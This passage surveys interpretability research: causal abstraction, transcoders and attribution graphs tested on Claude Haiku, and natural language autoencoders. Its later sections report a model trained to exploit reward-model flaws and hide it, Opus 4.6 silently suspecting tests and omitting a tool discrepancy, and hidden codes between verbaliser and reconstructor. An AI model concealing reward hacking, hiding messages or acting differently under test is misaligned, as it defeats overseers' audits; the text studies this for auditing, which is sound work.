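In a third experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used. For three comparisons A, B and C, the formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a separate network to follow each formula, with the intermediate values in chosen units of the second layer. They then tested both formulas on both networks.

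| Formula the network was trained on | Linear map, first formula | Linear map, second formula | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| B and (A or C) | about 65% | about 100% | 100% for both |

The linear maps identified the right formula both times, while the non-linear maps barely distinguished between the two formulas. This is good evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence for linear ones, because the training had placed the intermediate values where they could easily be recovered with a linear map. A network that learns by itself may not store them that way.

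### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, every algorithm fits the network. Between these extremes, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

The choice would be easy if networks stored everything linearly, but the evidence is mixed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store information non-linearly, with each symbol as a direction and its position as a length. But they know of no variable that a pretrained large language model uses and stores this way. Storage that looks non-linear can turn out to be linear, as the board in Othello-GPT did when Nanda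 and colleagues relabelled the discs.

### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers had a similar argument long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. On a simple view, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, and a rock warming in the sun goes through three different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second state B, then by this standard the rock has carried out the program.

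David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if each component of the computation's states corresponds to a separate part of the system. These parts must also affect one another as the computation requires, including in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock fail this test because they don't determine what would have happened if the program had been in a different state.

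Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, since an interchange intervention tests what would happen if one component had a different value. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter's theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the original. But the theorem applies only to networks that, unlike a rock, solve the task and keep their inputs distinct.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but say that not all of them explain it. They illustrate this with two circuits for the task with two pairs of items. The first circuit compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. The second computes the answer in a single step and stores it as D₂. It also stores whether the first pair matches, as D₁, but never uses that value.

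A researcher can still find the first circuit's algorithm in the second by defining "the second pair matches" as "D₁ and D₂ agree". If the first pair matches and the second does not, then D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. These disagree, so the definition gives the right result. Now suppose the researcher wants to change only the result for the first pair. Neither pair would then match, so the answer should become 1. The researcher has to set D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, which means writing the final answer into the circuit by hand.

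This translation gives the researcher complete control over the circuit, but it would mislead an engineer about the effects of damage. Damaging D₁ would not change the second circuit's answers, but damaging the corresponding part of the first circuit would cause errors.

Geiger and colleagues think such control may be all one can ask of an explanation for a fixed set of inputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by making two comparisons should also manage it with arrows, if they can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits a network only through a contrived translation gives no reason to expect the same of the network.

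### Limiting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This may suit neural networks, because a later layer can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. But the restriction assumes that networks store information this way, so the results cannot test that assumption. Allowing only linear maps also does not prevent every false match. The misleading patches in the previous section were linear. Sutter and colleagues also sometimes found that a linear map matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

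A second option is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In the experiments with language models, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The earlier success on the untrained model had therefore depended on the reused names.

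However, the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that would make a lookup table fail but not the algorithm. Inputs of the same kind are not enough, because in the experiment with the two formulas, the non-linear maps still matched each network to the formula it had not been trained on, even when tested on freshly generated items. The right change is obvious for names but may be hard to find for other tasks. Geiger and colleagues cite promising work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency.

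Researchers could also account for complexity by reporting how accurate a match is for each size of map. For the largest Pythia model, this would have shown a difference that was not visible with the eight-layer map. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers became perfectly accurate, and by the end a linear map came close. The network had made the relevant information easier to extract as it learned the task. Researchers can use a curve like this to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but not to decide which map to believe. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

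Geiger and colleagues favour simple algorithms because networks that generalise well often seem to do so by finding compact solutions, so a compact algorithm may better predict what a network does on new inputs. This is a reasonable starting point for a search, but a network can also use a messy method. Many of the neurons in Othello-GPT, for example, appear to follow rules that fail in some positions.

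### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations of the same network may also pass tests of this kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

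A network may have several circuits because some of its units are redundant. Suppose two units each detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, and the network answers yes if either unit is active. Removing either one alone doesn't change the network's answers, so two circuits, each using only one of the units, both reproduce its behaviour. As with the two halves of the mouse cortex, an experimenter has to intervene on both units to see what either contributes.

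A match with several algorithms is harder to interpret. If one part of a layer matches a + b and another matches b + c, the network may compute both sums, or it may only preserve enough information for a map to recover both. Repeating the same test on more inputs of the same kind would not necessarily distinguish these possibilities.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat a successful match as necessary but not sufficient, and compare networks with one another instead. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of one should resemble the other about as much as it resembles its original. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1.

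They tested this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four procedures that sort the list and two that count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task. Two networks can therefore give the same answers in different ways, and choosing which algorithm to attribute to a network is not always just a matter of description.

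However, Sun and Toneva count two sets of activations as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other, so their method also depends on an assumption about how networks store information. The method can indicate that two networks share an algorithm without identifying it.

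## Readable substitutes for part of a model

Researchers can test whether a network follows an algorithm only after someone has thought of the algorithm, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has. Another approach is to train a more readable substitute for part of the model and trace how the substitute reaches an answer. This can reveal steps that nobody would have guessed. But these are the substitute's steps, and researchers need to do further work to show that the model follows them too.

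### Transcoders

Researchers usually replace a model's MLPs. An SAE describes an activation but not what the network does with it, so it is not enough to replace an MLP. Even with one SAE for the MLP's input and another for its output, an input feature's effect on an output feature would depend on which other features were active, because the MLP is non-linear.

A transcoder imitates the MLP. It receives the MLP's input and is trained to predict the MLP's output, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, and its training also rewards accuracy and penalises feature activity. Each feature responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output, which makes its effect on a later feature much easier to calculate. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how GPT-2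 Small handles "greater than" comparisons.

Anthropic uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Its features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, which shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced that chain to features in the first layer.

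### Attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives a complete substitute for the model. For an 18-layer research model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

Uncorrected, the substitute is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At each layer, they add the difference between the original's output and the substitute's as a fixed quantity, called an error node. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the same correction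 would also make a transcoder with random features match the original.

For a single prompt, the contributions to a feature's input add up. If feature s has activity aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight w, it contributes aₛw to the input of t. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, and the two features supply five-sixths of it.

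An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer, typically leaving about a tenth of the nodes. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have used a memorised association between Dallas and Austin in sentences like this.

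The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both promoted "Austin". Other arrows ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. They changed the activity of some features, added the resulting change to Haiku's own MLP outputs, and ran Haiku's later layers on the result. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

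For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento".

| Part of the experiment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The "Texas" and "California" features | Substitute |
| The arrows between features | Substitute |
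| The layers that process the change | Original |
| The answer "Sacramento" | Original |

The researchers made the swap in Haiku itself. The same test in the substitute would have shown only that the graph describes the substitute. If the "Texas" features had been an artefact of the transcoder, replacing them would probably not have made Haiku answer with the capital of California. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats the experiment as the best available standard because Haiku's answer could have contradicted the graph, but notes that the test is only partly independent, since the features still belong to the transcoder.

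Some of the other effects are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues note that direct effects between features are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. An arrow's strength is calculated from how far one feature's output lies along the direction that the next feature reads, so with attention patterns fixed, changing the first feature must change the second by about the predicted amount. "Texas" weakened when the researchers suppressed "Dallas", which is probably an effect of this kind. Effects further along, above all on the model's answer, are a better test of the graph.

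The swap also doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on Texas. Suppose "Austin" gets 2 points through Texas and 3 directly from Dallas. Removing the Texas route leaves "Austin" with 3 points. If the researchers then activate "California" at twice the usual strength, "Sacramento" gets 4 points and becomes the answer, even though most of the support for "Austin" came from the direct route. This concern is realistic because Ameisen and colleagues often had to push suppressed features below zero and activate new ones well above their typical level.

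Similar results from other models make it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of one transcoder. *MicroLens* (2026) gave the same prompt to Gemma 3 4B and used "lenses", which translate activations directly into words. Texas became readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it for California there again produced "Sacramento". But for cities outside the United States, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77 per cent of cases, as we would expect if the model had memorised the city and its capital as a pair. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a "Texas" circuit through Llama 3.1 8B's own neurons, without training a substitute.

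### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5 per cent.

A graph explains less when more of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. For one example prompt, 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes came from features or prompt tokens, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. With ordinary transcoders, the figures were 78 and 37 per cent. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open implementation, reports about 95 and 80 per cent for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

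These graphs sometimes leave out the important part of a computation. When Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. In another case, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the method copies attention patterns without explaining them.

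Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence that the method can find an intermediate step, but not that it usually does.

Long chains of arrows are also less reliable than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its corrected substitute, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. However, across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

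### The right output by other steps

Reducing the reconstruction error would not remove every problem, because a transcoder can produce the right output in the wrong way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this happens in a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The network treats each number separately. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned to do almost exactly the same. He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), in the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised p as a whole and produced all three 1s at once.

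A simple version of this shortcut has activity

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and outputs s in each of the first three places. On p, the activity is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. The shortcut needs one active feature where the network's own method needs three, and training favours it because it penalises active features. Olah found that such shortcuts depended on both the amount of repetition and the strength of this penalty. In one experiment, p made up only 5 per cent of the data.

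The difference appears as soon as the input changes slightly:

| First three inputs | Output of the network | Output of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

In the network, changing the first input affects only the first output. In the shortcut, it affects all three. A table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, records how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

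| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 (network), 1 (shortcut) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Olah therefore proposes training transcoders to match the network's Jacobian J as well as its output, by adding the penalty ‖J − Jₜ‖², where Jₜ is the transcoder's Jacobian. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute for a large model, but one can estimate the penalty by comparing Jv with Jₜv for random vectors v. In the toy model, this removed the shortcut, although some of the remaining features were still slightly inaccurate.

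A transcoder could still satisfy the penalty with features that have large derivatives but are barely active, and so contribute little to the output. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads each concept over several neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared Jacobians in real language models. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. (For Olah's table, treating each Jacobian as a list of nine numbers gives 3 / (√3 × 3), or 0.58.) Nearly all of the similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons in the original MLP. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05 and varied more between training runs.

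Given Olah's doubts about perfect matching, a low score doesn't prove that the transcoder is wrong. But in the later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons gave at least as good a match as the transcoder did. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only derivatives, not the effects of larger interventions. They also found features, such as one for the colour red, that usefully separated meanings mixed together in single neurons, though they are unsure whether the model itself represents these meanings separately.

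Cross-layer transcoders have another way to take shortcuts, since an early feature can write directly to a late layer. The training penalty favors this because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as √4, or 2, while four separate features with the same activity, each writing to one layer, would count as 4 in total. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting shorter chains may differ from the model's own. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer graph did not.

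### A language model with known features

In most language models, nobody knows the true features, so researchers cannot check directly whether a transcoder has found them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small five-layer model that allows this check, and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to the output for any token. This forced the neurons to specialise. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

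The output of such an MLP is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder to recover these vectors in one layer, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. They matched each known vector to the most similar learned one and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Method | Average similarity to the true vectors | Reconstruction error |
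|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder does better because it has to predict the output from the MLP's input, which looks harder than the SAE's task of reproducing an output it receives. An SAE can use any convenient set of vectors that adds up to the output, but a transcoder also has to work out from the input when each one should be active.

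The transcoder may outperform the SAE only because it has the same form as the MLP it imitates. To test this, the researchers changed the number of active features and how the transcoder selects them. With four active features instead of eight, the transcoder still scored 0.661, compared with 0.378 for the SAE. This addresses part of the concern, but the MLP is still much sparser than those in ordinary language models.

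The transcoder was also far from completely successful. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.709 are about 45 degrees apart, even though the reconstruction error was only 1 per cent. The experiment tested features within a single layer, so it doesn't directly support the arrows between layers in an attribution graph.

### Which steps belong to Haiku

The best-supported part of the Dallas explanation is the step from a state to its capital. Changing the state changed Haiku's own answer as the graph predicted, which a shortcut in the transcoder would not explain. Haiku's output also gives some support for the separate role of "capital", since suppressing the features that promote capitals led to other kinds of answer.

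The step from Dallas to Texas is less certain. Haiku named other capitals when the researchers suppressed "Dallas", but it might have done the same if it had memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas. The "Texas" features were active on a prompt that never mentions Texas, which suggests that Haiku had worked out the state. However, the transcoder could have made part of that inference itself if it had learned to respond to the names of Texan cities. The Gemma experiment makes this explanation less likely, but it used a different model.

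So far, the direct arrow from Dallas to Austin has been shown only in the substitute. Haiku may have memorised the pair, or the cross-layer transcoder may have skipped steps that Haiku performs. The swap cannot distinguish these possibilities, because Haiku could output "Sacramento" in either case. A better test would suppress "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their normal level. If Haiku then assigned a much lower probability to "Austin", it would have to be using something about Dallas besides the state that those features represent.

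The number of "Texas" features and the exact strengths of the arrows are also properties of the substitute, and another training run could change them. Neither account explains how Haiku's attention heads select the word "Dallas", because the researchers copied the attention patterns from Haiku and held them fixed during the interventions.

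## Sentences that rebuild an activation

Someone still has to label a transcoder's features and interpret the arrows between them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in ordinary sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method, which Anthropic researchers developed and used to audit Claude models before release. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train on, so the method scores a description by how well the original activation can be recovered from it.

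### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs describing the activation. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h.

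Training tries to minimise the average reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser outputs words, which training cannot adjust by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement instead. Descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors become more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, then

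FVE = 1 − L/V.

A reconstructor that always returned the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. With V = 0.5 and L = 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Keeping the text in English

Nothing in L rewards readable text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation from a later layer as input. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

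Training therefore began with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from the word probabilities it had learned in the warm start.

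The descriptions are in English because of the warm start and the penalty, not because reconstruction requires it. The warm start also shaped their content. Claude wrote its lists from the passages without seeing any activations, so a description may read like a report of a model's thoughts because Claude was told to write that way.

The two copies could still have developed a code hidden in the wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in what the words mean, though that meaning can help the reconstructor without being true.

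### A rabbit and a mouse

The best-known test uses a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 continued it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of Opus's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus does this too.

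Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the first result from the second, and added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time. When they added the difference with enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but some lines were broken.

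As in the Dallas experiment, the original model's output could have contradicted the prediction. However, a vector that points towards "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, and this did not change Opus's rhyme. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The evidence for a plan stored at the line break is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

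In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, without naming the desired answer, and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something Opus uses to choose its answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear on Anthropic's public service.

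In other cases, the researchers could check the NLA's descriptions against a different kind of evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

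### Invented details

The descriptions also contain things that are not in the input text, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in one description of the rabbit couplet. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) give the results for Opus 4.6 in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Claims about themes were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for claims about people and other named things and 24 per cent for claims about details.

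False claims usually had some connection to the text. For example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that a passage about Korean historical records didn't mention. False claims were about equally common throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those were more often true. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, so nobody knows the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most to an auditor.

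### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the test itself in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

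For example, in the three-unit network from the first section, an input of 3 produces the activation (3, 0, 3) and an output that depends on unit 3 but not unit 1. A reconstructor could look for the number in a description and put it in units 1 and 3.

| Description | True? | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| "The input is 3." | yes | (3, 0, 3) |
| "The input is 3, and the output depends on unit 3." | yes | (3, 0, 3) |
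| "The input is 3, and the output depends on unit 1." | no | (3, 0, 3) |

All three descriptions get a perfect score. An intervention would expose the false one, since setting unit 1 to 0 leaves the output at 3.

Even the part of a description that identifies the activation can be false. Suppose the verbaliser always adds 1 to the input and the reconstructor always subtracts it. The verbaliser then describes (3, 0, 3) as "The input is 4", and the reconstructor turns that back into (3, 0, 3). Every description is false, yet the FVE is 1. Paraphrasing would not reveal the problem, because the reconstructor would return the same activation for "the number given was four". A second reconstructor, trained separately, would reveal it by returning (4, 0, 4).

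*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes like this in small models trained on stories written to a template. In one story, Mia was in a forest and had a compass, but the verbaliser placed her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction still scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor was relying more on the false words than on the true one. Such codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. The coded words lost most of their influence when Dingeto switched to a separately trained reconstructor.

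Training removes some irrelevant text. Zhang and Turner added the same sentence to every warm-start description. It said that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but stopped after fewer than 100 steps of the main training. Descriptions have a length limit, so a sentence that never changes takes up space that could hold information useful to the reconstructor. But a false claim can survive if it varies with the activation, as "The input is 4" does.

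Šekrst and Geld suggest testing each claim about an activation's role by editing the claim and reconstructing the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, as it does when "unit 3" becomes "unit 1" in the table, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

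### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then look for other evidence. They never treat a good reconstruction as proof, so it is fair to ask whether the hypotheses are useful.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model was first trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then audited the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in its graders. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training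 data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The NLA's own training text did not include the invented documents. However, its two halves started as copies of the altered model, which had been trained on them, so the verbaliser might have drawn on what it had learned from them rather than on the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which counts against this explanation because it suggests that the choice of activation matters.

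The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They found such signs in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they varied things that should affect its beliefs. Steering the model towards "this is a test" increased the signs, and making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce them.

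Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But an activation that represented only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Some descriptions counted as awareness, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", fit this explanation. Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to corroborate descriptions is easiest to follow where it matters least. Researchers can trace a switch into Russian to the training data, but they may have nothing to compare with a description of a hidden belief in a released model.

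### What the text adds to the input

A description might also be accurate but contain nothing an auditor couldn't learn from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier kinds of verbaliser on questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with the same language model given the original text instead of activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline and the better verbaliser each answered 64 per cent of questions correctly, while the other verbaliser answered 38 per cent correctly.

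They then trained a model on invented facts about invented people, so that a verbaliser without this training could get the facts only from the model's activations. Neither verbaliser answered any question correctly. In the reverse experiment, they trained the verbalisers, but not the model, on the facts. The verbalisers' accuracy should have been zero, but it was between 12 and 50 per cent, depending on the method and the question. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since there were few possible answers, but the verbalisers were apparently reporting facts from their own training.

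An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two rarely differ this much in what they have learned. Errors of the second kind are therefore less likely, but it is also harder to tell whether a correct statement came from the activation or the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks they used to track their NLAs during training.

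Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose harder questions for this reason. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen information that it could not report from the text. That information was still in the text, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three properties far better than Qwen from the documents alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model may gain less from an NLA.

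### Better reconstruction and worse descriptions

If reconstruction tested individual claims, changing a true claim to a false one should make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto tested this on 1,517 specific claims from an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructions were good, with an average score of 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of the changes made them noticeably worse. The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a separate check, Dingeto could recover a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

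The score depended mainly on the gist of the description. Paraphrased descriptions kept 89 per cent of the score, while descriptions with the content words masked kept 4 per cent. Probes also recovered the gist of the input from single activations about three times as accurately as specific facts, so many of the details may not be in the activation. This could explain some of the invented details, because the warm start taught the verbaliser to quote and name things, and it still does so when the activation contains little more than a topic.

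Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters by having Claude write false descriptions for it. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm start, although a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible. For the normal NLA, that share fell from 21 per cent to only 7.6 per cent during the main training. However, the false descriptions usually still quoted the passage's final word correctly. An NLA trained to write only the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few true words may account for most of the score.

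Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar decline when they repeated Anthropic's training on three open models. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text did not support 76 to 93 per cent of claims. The rise differs from the steady error rate in the Claude NLAs, perhaps because the models and judges were different.

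The same descriptions were still informative. A judge who saw only a description from one of the released NLAs picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Evidently, a description can convey what a passage is about even when most of its claims are wrong.

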